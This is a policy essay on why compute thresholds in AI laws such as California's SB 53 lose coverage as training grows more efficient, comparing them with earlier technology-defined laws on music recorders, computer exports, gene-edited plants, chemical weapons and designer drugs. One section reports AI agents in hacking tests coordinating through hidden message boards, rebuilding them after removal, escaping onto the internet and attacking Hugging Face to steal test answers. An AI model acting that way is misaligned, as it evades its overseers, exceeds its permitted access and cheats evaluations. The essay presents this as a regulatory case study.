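On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reported McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, and called the news "really bad" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. But McCandlish said *most* models, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure was consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and that methods discovered since had cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3. If both guesses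 are right, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and an agreement with a limit somewhat below that would still work for now, with very little room to spare.

Nesov also raised a problem with how operations are counted. A chip can perform at least twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit numbers are less precise, but California's definition counts both kinds of operation equally. Two companies could therefore use the same chips for the same time and report quite different totals.

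Other figures published that autumn also suggest that training improved quickly, though they do not show how much of this came from better methods. OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that since about February 2026 the loss had been improving seven times as fast as from 2022 through 2025. More compute, better algorithms, or training data that happened to resemble OpenAI's code could each produce such a change.

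Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use this loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their progress. A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, because a more efficient pretraining method would bring a developer to the limit sooner instead of letting it make more progress while staying under the limit. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would also miss much of the recent progress.

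### Did the threshold miss the attack on Hugging Face?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has become the main example of what California's law fails to cover. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, summarized in its newsletter what OpenAI researchers told a security conference on 5 August. Agents in separate tests of hacking skill had been leaving messages for one another since May, apparently starting when researchers forgot to give one model a file it needed and it tried to ask others for it. Some agents then gained administrator rights on company systems, and on 4 July their changes caused an outage that alerted the staff.

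OpenAI withdrew those rights, fixed the weakness, removed the agents' message board and continued training. Within days the agents had built another board. Together they got into internal networks and from there onto the internet, where they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Records of their reasoning suggest that some recognised they had gone beyond the test's intended scope and carried on anyway.

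According to IT之家, McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident unregulated. California's government gave what may be a different explanation, that the attack did not meet SB 53's *reporting* threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If the obstacle was that nobody had died or been injured, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the attack even if its models had used 10^28 operations.

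Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. But that bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so it would have had the same compute problem. The two explanations also call for different fixes. A lower threshold would bring more models under the law, while a broader definition of an incident would require developers to report more of what those models do. The attack is good evidence that the law needed a broader definition, but uncertain evidence that it needed a lower threshold. McCandlish's figures are much stronger evidence for lowering the threshold.

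OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 but described that figure as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two figures. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research, as well as the size of single training runs.

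David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models use around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, so the rules would also reach developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that compliance costs a rich company little relative to its income, so the rules would give established laboratories an advantage over smaller rivals.

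Four days later, McCandlish's disclosure weakened the first part of this argument. If several of the models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations, a threshold near 10^27 would miss them, and the gap between a leading model and the proposed line is often less than tenfold. The worry about small firms is more reasonable, but how serious it is depends on the rest of the law. The computation for a training run of 10^25 operations costs roughly $7 million to $20 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but a hobbyist could not. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers above that level. If the lower threshold applied only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, as California's strictest duties do now, most of the firms Sacks has in mind would be exempt.

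A better objection is that the lower limit would also become outdated. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 restores the coverage lost to a tenfold gain in efficiency. By the formula, the next tenfold gain would take about two years at the slow rate of progress and seven months at the fast one. Some Claude models may already be close to 10^25.

### Hooker's critique and the idea of a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, had predicted much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold fixed in advance was likely to fail. Better data, fine-tuning and techniques applied when the model is used improve it while adding little or nothing to its training compute. She also doubted that anyone could say which risks would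 appear at 10^26 operations, since scaling laws predict loss far better than particular abilities.

In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from Abu Dhabi released only seven months earlier. Llama 3 was less than a twentieth of Falcon's size, but its developers trained it on far more text, so training took about a fifth as many operations. A fivefold drop in seven months is faster than Ho and colleagues' average, but Falcon was inefficient even for its time.

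Heim and Koessler accept many of these points but defend compute as a first filter, followed by closer tests. In the Institute for Law & AI's paper on thresholds, Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter also recommend compute as an initial trigger for scrutiny, combined with other measures. Compute may be good enough as a crude filter if a better examination follows.

This is a good answer to half of Hooker's case. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the examination corrects the mistake after some paperwork. But a dangerous model that the filter misses is never examined, and more efficient training causes mistakes of this second kind. The defence therefore works best for a threshold low enough to include many harmless models, with light duties for those that turn out to be safe. It works badly for the American state laws, which give officials no other way to cover a model that falls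 below the threshold.

### Who gains most from a new method

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), offer a different reason to keep watching the biggest users of compute. A more efficient method lets more people reach a given level of ability, which they call the access effect, and lets everyone reach a higher level with the compute they already have, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a leader trains with 10^27 operations and a follower with 10^25, and a breakthrough makes both a hundred times as efficient. The follower can now do what the leader did before, but the leader can do what would previously have taken 10^29 operations, and is as far ahead as before.

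On this view, new dangers should appear first at the companies with the most compute, where governments are already looking. The formula also gives the length of the warning. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present ability after 4.2 years if r is 3, or after about 13 months if r is 60. Actual delays among large developers are shorter. According to the Center for AI Safety, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

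Anthropic's figures show a weakness in using this argument to defend thresholds. Pilz, Heim and Brown were writing about how much compute a company has, but the laws' thresholds apply to the compute used to train a single model. A company can own an enormous number of chips, use most of them for experiments and for serving customers, and still advance the frontier with a training run below 10^26. The same companies may then stay in the lead while the laws no longer cover their models.

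The argument also depends on the leaders learning of the new method and getting more out of it by using more compute. For a type (a) breakthrough, both conditions usually hold. Rivals reproduced reasoning models within months, and better methods have generally worked better with more compute. After such a breakthrough, governments would still have a useful early warning, but they would lose most of their power to contain what followed, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after a better one overtakes it. They would lose the warning too if a small company kept the method secret, or if ability stopped improving beyond a modest amount of compute, as it might for the brain-like systems that Byrnes expects.

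With type (b), the companies with the most chips would probably stay ahead, since running models for longer also takes chips, but their training totals would be a poor measure of that lead. Type (c) would weaken the defence more. If systems learned mainly from experience on the job, the company with the most customers, or the most varied ones, might lead, and the size of its original training run would hardly matter. A type (d) breakthrough would keep the biggest companies ahead and put dangerous models within reach of thousands of others whom officials had no reason to watch.

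## What happened to earlier laws when the technology changed

Compute thresholds for AI date only from 2023, which is too recent to show how well such rules work over time. Lawmakers have tied other rules to technology for much longer, and in some cases statutes, judgments and official reviews record what happened when people found a new way to do what the law regulated. Five cases cover most ways of writing such a rule: a music law based on a kind of device, export limits based on speed, plant rules based on a method, a weapons treaty based on purpose, and drug laws meant to cover substances nobody had made yet.

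### The Rio and the computer exception

In the late 1980s Japanese companies began to sell digital tape recorders for the home. Each generation of cassette copies sounds worse than the last, but digital copies stay almost perfect. Record companies fought the machines for several years before the two industries agreed on a bill, which Congress passed as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. It required makers of any "digital audio recording device" to pay a small royalty on each one and to build in a system that let owners copy an original but blocked copies of the copy. In return, record companies gave up the right to sue people for copying music at home.

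Six years later, Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a player about the size of a cassette that held roughly an hour of music. Owners stored songs on a computer and moved them to the player by cable. The MP3 format made this practical by shrinking sound files to about a twelfth of their size with little loss of quality. The Rio had no copy-control system and Diamond paid no royalty, so the record companies' association sued.

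The federal appeals court's decision in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999) depended on three nested definitions. A recording device is one whose primary purpose is to copy a "digital musical recording", which is a physical object that holds only sounds and the data needed to play them. A compact disc qualifies, but a hard drive doesn't, because it also holds word processors and other programs. The Rio could copy only from a hard drive, so legally it was not copying a digital musical recording. The computer fell outside the Act too, since copying music is not its primary purpose.

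According to Internet Library, the lower court had read the same words as covering the Rio, although it refused to stop sales. It warned that an exemption for hard drives would gut the Act, because any manufacturer could escape it by passing the music through a computer first. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but replied that Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose. Diamond had produced an affidavit from someone involved in the original negotiations, and told the court that the computer industry would have fought the bill without the exemption.

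The Act failed to cover some systems, and its main duty also required little in practice, because MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes for a copy-control system to read. Under the technical standard, a device that received a file without codes had to label its own copy as an original, which other machines could then copy freely. The Rio could not transfer its files to other devices, so it allowed less copying without a copy-control system than the system would have permitted.

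More general wording might not have helped. An earlier Senate draft covered sounds fixed "by any method now known or later developed", but it still required the object to hold only sounds, which was the assumption that failed.

The ruling came almost seven years after the Act passed. For most of that time the Act had little to regulate, because digital tape never became popular in American homes. Congress has not rewritten the definitions since. In 2001 the same appeals court held that users of Napster, a service for swapping music files, could not rely on the Act's protection for home copying, because that protection didn't extend to computers either. In 2020 another appeals court used similar reasoning to exempt car stereos that copy discs onto a built-in hard drive. Record companies had to rely mainly on ordinary copyright suits for protection, and later on licensed downloads and streaming.

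### Speed limits for exported computers

The United States also restricted exports of fast computers, which can help a buyer design weapons or break codes. For more than a decade, officials measured speed by "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the threshold for a supercomputer, which had been 195 MTOPS until early that year.

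Ordinary computers kept catching up with US export limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer that the US government had classed as a weapon. The level at which a computer came under national security controls had been 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it rose to 2,000. A separate limit applied to computers shipped without an individual licence to "Tier 3" countries, which included China and Russia. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) set that limit at 28,000 MTOPS in October 2000. Three months later, *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2001) raised it to 85,000 in the President's sixth revision of the controls. In March 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised it again to 190,000, almost seven times the limit of seventeen months earlier.

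Each of these notices gave progress in computing as the reason for raising the limit, but the computation needed to design a warhead had not risen. Officials raised the limit because they would otherwise have had to require licences for machines that anyone could buy in a shop. Each increase also meant that more powerful computers no longer needed a licence. Legislators face the same choice with AI thresholds as chips get cheaper.

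The second problem was a new way of building fast computers. In 1994 two researchers at NASA, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, linked sixteen ordinary PC processors with standard network cables and ran them as one machine. By 2003 Virginia Tech had built the world's third-fastest computer from 1,100 Power Macs. A government that could buy enough ordinary machines no longer needed to import a supercomputer, so the export limit could fail to deny it that computing power. This resembles a type (d) breakthrough in AI, which would make specialised hardware unnecessary.

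Officials replaced the measure in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that the old measure had failed to keep up with changes in computer design and no longer served national security. The old measure treated clusters of cheap processors as equivalent to specially built "vector" supercomputers, which apply one operation to a long row of numbers at once and were more useful for military work. It also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips had begun performing in large quantities for sound and video. Counting these operations could by itself overstate a cheap machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two.

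The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives each processor a weight:

adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × peak speed)

Each processor's speed is multiplied by a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and the limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, but a cluster of ordinary processors reached it only at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters on the public list of the world's fastest computers had shown that China could already reach that level. It no longer tried to deny other countries computing power that they could assemble from ordinary parts.

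Finding a better measure took years. People had suggested alternatives since 1999, including counting processors and adding memory or network speed to the formula. The Bureau found that each was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The new number later went out of date too. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reproduces a later rule showing that the countries that coordinate these controls agreed in December 2009 to raise the limit, and that the President's report to Congress followed in February 2011.

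Frequent revision also left mistakes in the regulations. One clause exempted controlled computers of 500 MTOPS or less from an extra review. Once the main controls started at 2,000 MTOPS, in 1998, the clause exempted nothing. The Bureau admitted in 2006 that officials had repeatedly overlooked the clause. Another limit, used for controls against terrorism, was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from 1985.

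This case is the closest of the five to a compute threshold, and it is a mixed precedent. The limits lasted a long time only because officials could change them by regulation, and most of the changes relaxed them. AI thresholds may instead need to fall as methods improve, and companies are less likely to ask for that.

### The same cabbage before and after a ruling

A 2001 European directive regulates genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which it defines as organisms with genetic material altered in a way that doesn't occur naturally. A company must have the risks assessed and get authorisation before selling a GMO, and must then label and trace it. But the directive exempts certain techniques of mutagenesis, which changes an organism's genes without inserting foreign DNA. In traditional mutagenesis, breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and keep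 the few useful plants.

In 2012 researchers described CRISPR, a technique that lets a breeder cut DNA and change a few letters at a chosen place. It is faster and more precise than radiation, and the resulting plant may contain no foreign DNA. CRISPR is also a form of mutagenesis, so for six years breeders did not know whether the exemption covered it. A French farmers' union and eight other associations brought a case, and the question went to the EU's highest court.

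The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) explains why newer mutagenesis techniques came under the full rules of the EU's GMO directive. All mutagenesis produces GMOs because it alters genes in a way that doesn't occur naturally, but the directive exempts techniques that breeders have conventionally used and that have a long safety record. The newer techniques might carry risks like those of inserting a foreign gene, because they can produce the same effects, and they allow breeders to create new varieties far faster than radiation does. Exempting them would therefore defeat the directive's aim of protecting health and the environment.

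Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, photographed a gene-edited cabbage he was growing before and after the ruling. "It's still the same plant," he said, as quoted by EU Law Analysis (2018). "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO."

Whether the law had failed depends on how dangerous one thinks gene editing is. The farmers' union could reasonably say that the directive had worked, because a powerful new method that arrived eleven years after it passed came under scrutiny without any amendment. The European Commission disagreed in a 2021 study, concluding that the rules were unfit for plants made by certain new techniques. It said that the requirements could be out of proportion to the risk and that some edited plants could not be identified. No laboratory test can distinguish a plant with a small edit from a natural mutant with the same DNA, so an inspector can't tell which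 one needed an authorisation.

The European Commission proposed a new law on gene-edited plants in July 2023, and the Parliament and Council adopted it on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules remain in effect until then. The new law will start to apply about ten years after the ruling and sixteen years after CRISPR gene editing appeared.

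The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. They are exempt from most GMO rules, though their seed needs a label and organic farmers may not use them. All other edited plants are category 2 and still need authorisation. The regulation defines category 1 with numerical limits. A targeted edit may replace or insert up to 20 letters of DNA, or delete any number, with at most three such changes in each stretch that codes for a protein. The total may not exceed 20 changes per copy of the plant's basic genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, may have 120. Plants edited to tolerate weedkiller or to produce a known insecticide are always in category 2.

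This is much closer to regulating the product, but access to the easier route still depends on the method. Only plants made by targeted mutagenesis or by inserting genes from plants that breeders could cross with the crop qualify. If somebody invents a technique that fits neither definition, the resulting plants will fall under the 2001 rules, even if their DNA is identical to that of a category 1 plant. The Commission may adjust the numerical criteria as science advances.

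Canada's rules apply to the product, whether the breeder used genetic engineering, radiation or ordinary crossing. Since 1996 its Seeds Regulations have required an authorisation for "plants with novel traits". The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Directive 2000-07* defines these as plants with an intentionally introduced trait that is new to the species and could affect the plant's safety for people or the environment. By 2023 the agency had assessed over 90 plants that tolerate weedkillers, more than 25 of them conventionally bred. Europe's GMO rules would not have applied to those conventional plants, though such plants can encourage resistant weeds just as engineered ones can.

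CRISPR therefore created no legal emergency in Canada. It did increase an old uncertainty, because the rule made developers decide whether a trait was new and whether it might do harm. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Directive 94-08* tells them to rely on their expertise and the scientific literature, and lets them ask the agency if they are unsure. Breeders wanted something firmer, and after a consultation in 2021 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2023) issued guidance with clearer criteria for when a plant needs authorisation, which it hoped would reduce subjective interpretation. Plants that contain foreign DNA always need authorisation, as do plants with a new, commercially useful tolerance to a weedkiller. Otherwise the agency treats an edited plant like any other.

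After 27 years of judging plants by their traits, Canada adopted a trigger, the presence of foreign DNA, that depends largely on how a plant was made. An inspector can find foreign DNA in a plant, but in practice it is there because somebody used genetic engineering. The agency defended this trigger by citing its long experience with such plants. Canada adapted its rules in about two years with new guidance, while Europe needed a court case, a study and a new regulation.

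### A general ban and an old secret

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The definition covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1, the strictest, contains chemicals with a history as weapons and few peaceful uses.

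In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, at his front door in Salisbury, England. Novichok agents weren't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, although the Soviet Union had developed them during the Cold War, years before the treaty took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. A Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed the programme in 1992, before governments signed the treaty. The agents were still illegal to use this way, because poisoning someone isn't a purpose the treaty permits.

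Because the list had omitted Novichok agents, a state that made a small amount for use as a weapon broke the ban but had no specific duty to declare it, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change in October 2018, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a decision of the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty. The member states accepted it on 27 November 2019. The same day they adopted a second decision, the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), which followed a Russian proposal. These were the first changes to the schedules. According to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*, the two decisions added Novichok agents and a family of chemicals called carbamates, and took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

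Of the five cases, this one is the best evidence for rules based on purpose. For more than twenty years, the general ban covered a weapon that its lists did not name. The ban didn't prevent the attack, but a longer list might not have either. The test was an easy one, though, because murder with a nerve agent is a clear violation, so it offers little evidence of how well the wording works in doubtful cases.

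In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 of the hostages died, nearly all from the gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and governments disagreed for years about whether that covered spraying drugs that act on the brain. In December 2021 the member states decided that it did not, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions. Russia voted against. The case shows that a definition based on purpose can last a long time and still leave a serious question open, in this instance for nineteen years.

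### Drugs designed to stay off the list

Drug laws traditionally list banned substances by their chemical names. Around 1980, when the US Controlled Substances Act was only about ten years old, underground chemists in California began making small changes to fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. The resulting drugs had similar effects but were not on any list. The chemists made these changes, which were not scientific breakthroughs, to get around the law, and they could produce new versions faster than officials could list them.

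Congress responded with the Analogue Act of 1986. A substance counts as an analogue if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest categories. Most courts read the Act as also requiring that the substance have a substantially similar effect on the mind, or that the seller claim or intend that it does. The law treats an analogue sold for human consumption as a banned drug.

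Chemists have no agreed way to measure substantial similarity. Two molecules may differ by one atom and affect the body quite differently. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), experts disagreed about whether a stimulant called AET was similar enough to two banned hallucinogens. A federal judge in Colorado ruled the Act too vague to apply to AET, because a defendant could not have known in advance whether it was covered. Other courts have mostly upheld the Act. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove a defendant knew the substance was banned, or knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court thought this requirement reduced any vagueness. But the requirement did not make similarity easier to define, and prosecutors still had to argue the chemistry in each case.

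When new versions of fentanyl began killing large numbers of people, the government chose a firmer rule. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all "fentanyl-related substances", which it defined by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025. The definition covers thousands of possible drugs that nobody has made, and a chemist can check whether a molecule fits it. But it also covers substances that may be harmless or even medically useful, and it doesn't cover a drug made with a sixth kind of change, which would still have to be handled under the Analogue Act.

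Britain had long banned families of molecules by their structure, but new drugs appeared faster than officials could write definitions to cover them. The EU's drug monitoring agency recorded 101 new substances in 2014, about two a week. An expert panel considered an American-style analogue law that year and recommended a general ban on supply instead. Parliament then passed the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which defines drugs by their effect rather than their structure. It bans the supply of anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and ordinary food are exempt.

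The government's scientific advisers warned in 2015 that the ban was too broad and that prosecutors might be unable to prove a substance was psychoactive. The early cases gave them some support. In 2017, two trials over nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed because the defence argued that it was a medicine and therefore exempt. Later that year, the Court of Appeal ruled that canisters sold for parties were not medicines. The advisers had also concluded that "poppers", inhaled drugs that widen the blood vessels, fell outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2018, the Court of Appeal decided that indirect effects count too, which put the legal status of poppers in doubt again.

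A 2018 Home Office review found that the law had largely achieved its most immediate aim. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and use had fallen among the general population. But some sales had moved to street dealers, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The review can't separate the effect of the broad definition from that of other police work and earlier bans, but it is fairly clear that shops no longer found it worthwhile to look for a substance just outside the law. In November 2023, nitrous oxide also became a listed drug, partly so that police could act against people who possessed it for recreation.

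### New ideas, steady progress and evasion

| Law | Time before the trouble | Main cause | What failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US home recording, 1992 | 6 years to the Rio | New format, and a negotiated gap | Missed systems, empty duties | None to the definitions |
| US computer exports, MTOPS limits | A few years at most between increases | Steady progress, then clusters | Needless coverage, then missed computing power | Higher limits, new measure in 2006 |
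| EU plants, 2001 | 11 years to CRISPR | Conceptual breakthrough | Needless coverage, lost detection | New law, applying from 2028 |
| Canadian plants, 1996 | 16 years to CRISPR | The same breakthrough | Little, but unclear boundaries | New guidance in 2023 |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | 21 years to Salisbury | An old weapon missing from the list | Detection, while the ban held | New entries in force in 2020 |
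| US drug lists, 1970 | About 10 years | Deliberate evasion | Missed substances | Analogue ban in 1986, fentanyl class from 2018 |

Gene editing is the only clear case of a conceptual breakthrough disrupting a law. MP3 was a real invention, but Congress had already decided to leave computers out of the law, and bigger drives and faster connections would probably have exposed that gap eventually. Clusters were also a new idea, but they developed publicly over a decade. In the other cases, the causes were steady progress, an old secret, and people who redesigned a product because of how the law described it. Nvidia similarly designed chips to stay below American export limits.

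CRISPR brought more plants under the European GMO rules than the Commission later thought sensible, whereas people who worry that a discovery will overtake AI law mostly expect dangerous systems to escape the rules. The outcome depends on how a law treats things it doesn't mention. The GMO directive covers every unnatural alteration and then exempts a few old techniques, so it covers new techniques by default. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the British drug law also start from a general ban. The Home Recording Act started from a named device, so it didn't cover anything else. American compute thresholds also leave out what they don't specify, because a model below 10^26 operations has no obligations under them, however it works. A law that covers unknown methods by default still fails sometimes, but usually by burdening harmless things, which gives somebody a reason to complain and have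 it changed.

That protection has a drawback, because the gene-edited cabbage had to wait for a new law even if it was harmless. For AI, a general ban with exemptions would leave the legality of nearly every ordinary program in doubt, and no major AI law attempts it. The export limits also show that a law can cover a technology and still do little if the technology becomes cheap enough. Even if officials had kept the old limit in 2006, China would still have had its clusters.

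Broad wording mostly survived changes in technology. No court struck down the general ban on chemical weapons, Canada's test of novelty or the British definition of psychoactive substances, and the American analogue law survived despite its defeat in Colorado. But officials later added more specific rules in each case: new entries on a schedule, two fixed triggers for plants, a list of changes to the fentanyl molecule, and a separate ban on nitrous oxide. The specific rules made it clearer what the law covered and easier to enforce, while the general ones covered whatever the specific ones missed. The Home Recording Act failed when its definitions did because it had no general rule behind them.

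The uncertainty was also much harder on some people than others. A Canadian seed company with staff scientists can write to the regulator and wait for an answer, but a shopkeeper selling an obscure powder may learn whether it was legal only at trial, facing prison. Vague rules are easier to justify when the regulated parties are few and well advised, can ask beforehand, and face only civil penalties. The largest AI companies today fit that description, but thousands of small developers after a type (d) breakthrough would not.

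### Should laws be technology-neutral?

Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether statutes should avoid naming technologies. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses distinguishes four problems that follow technological change: a new activity may need its own law, people may not know how an existing law applies to it, a law may cover too much or too little, and a law may become obsolete because its purpose has gone or it no longer works. European breeders' experience shows why uncertainty is a separate problem. They spent six years not knowing whether CRISPR was exempt, and much of the harm to them came before the court ruled.

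Bennett Moses does not think neutral drafting solves these problems. A legislator can avoid naming a device and still rely on facts that later change, as Congress did when it assumed that music would be stored on objects containing only sounds. In a 2013 article she went further and argued that "technology" is a poor target for regulation. She argued that lawmakers should start from the harm or other problem that justifies a rule, and target a particular technology only if there is a reason to single it out. Canada's treatment of weedkiller tolerance fits this advice well, because resistant weeds are the same nuisance whether the crop was gene-edited or conventionally bred.

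In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Paul Ohm, an American scholar of technology law, argued that surveillance laws should name the technologies they cover. When Congress lets police use a particular kind of wiretap, it can weigh what that tool reveals about people. If the law doesn't name a technology, the power extends to later tools that may reveal far more, without legislators voting on whether that is acceptable. A law that names its technology goes out of date, which Ohm considers an advantage because it forces a fresh debate.

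His argument is strongest for powers given to the state. Police who lose a useful power have good reason to ask Congress for a new one. But when a safety duty lapses, the companies that no longer have to comply are pleased, and the people it protected may not notice. Even the well-organised beneficiaries of the Home Recording Act did not get Congress to rewrite its definitions, so obsolescence does not reliably make a legislature reconsider a law.

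AI regulation can combine the two positions. Ohm gives a reason to be specific about intrusive measures, such as monitoring what customers do in data centres or seizing a model. Bennett Moses gives a reason to define harms and basic duties without referring to particular methods. If methods then changed, a government could lose a particular inspection power, but developers would still be responsible for serious harm.

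### Laws that never made the news

All of this evidence is skewed toward failures. People write about a law when it produces an absurd result, an appeal or a reform, so famous failures are much easier to find than laws that kept working. Two US laws have kept working with little for anyone to report. The wire fraud statute of 1952 refers to "wire, radio, or television communication", and prosecutors now use it routinely against internet fraud. The Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices dates from 1938 and has outlasted several generations of media.

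The documents also tend to reflect the views of people who wanted change. The Commission criticized the GMO rules in a study that led to its own proposal to replace them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security described the faults of MTOPS in the notice that abolished it. Both may be right about the faults, but neither had much reason to discuss the years when the old rule worked. But the documents can understate failure too. When a law fails because it doesn't cover something it should, there may be no record of the failure, since nobody sues over a duty that never applied to them.

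The six cases in the table therefore can't show how often technology makes laws obsolete, or how much longer broad laws last than narrow ones. The comparison between Europe and Canada is the most informative because both were responding to the same discovery and regulating the same crops, but they differed in much besides the wording of their rules, including how strongly the public objected to genetic engineering. A proper estimate would require drawing a random sample of technology laws from, say, 1990 and following each one to the present, including those that no court or newspaper ever mentioned.

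## Rules aimed at what a system can do

Laws that name a device or a method tend to fail when people find another way to do the same thing. For AI, the obvious alternative is to name the dangerous ability itself, which lawmakers can do without predicting how developers will build AI. If an AI system shuts down a hospital's computers, the damage is the same whether training took 10^27 operations or 10^22, and whether the system is a transformer or a design nobody has invented yet. Governments worry most about a fairly short list of abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, breaking into well-defended networks and speeding up AI research beyond human supervision.

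Such a law would also be harder to get around. A company can get below a compute threshold by training more efficiently. To stay below a limit on hacking ability, it has to either make the model worse at hacking, as legislators intended, or cheat on the test. The duties can also match the danger, so an enormous model with no dangerous skills would face very few. Bans that define chemical weapons and psychoactive drugs by purpose or effect have lasted for similar reasons.

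Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the precautions each level would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The two state laws still use training compute to decide which developers must publish a framework.

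OpenAI's framework has already lasted through considerable change. In April 2025 the company described what a model would have to do to count as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. In September 2026 it applied the same two conditions to Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, and found for the first time that a model met them. Between those dates, several leading models dropped below California's compute threshold. But OpenAI still built Astra with pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the case shows that a description of an ability can remain usable through steady progress and is only weak evidence that one would remain usable after a conceptual breakthrough.

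### From a harm to a duty

To write a capability-based rule, a legislator has to name a harm, describe the ability that could cause it, choose a test, set the level at which the law applies, and decide what the developer must then do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because it covers every step.

OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks an ability closely only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to such a harm. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with the tools of 2021, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to put right. In 2025, three areas met these conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

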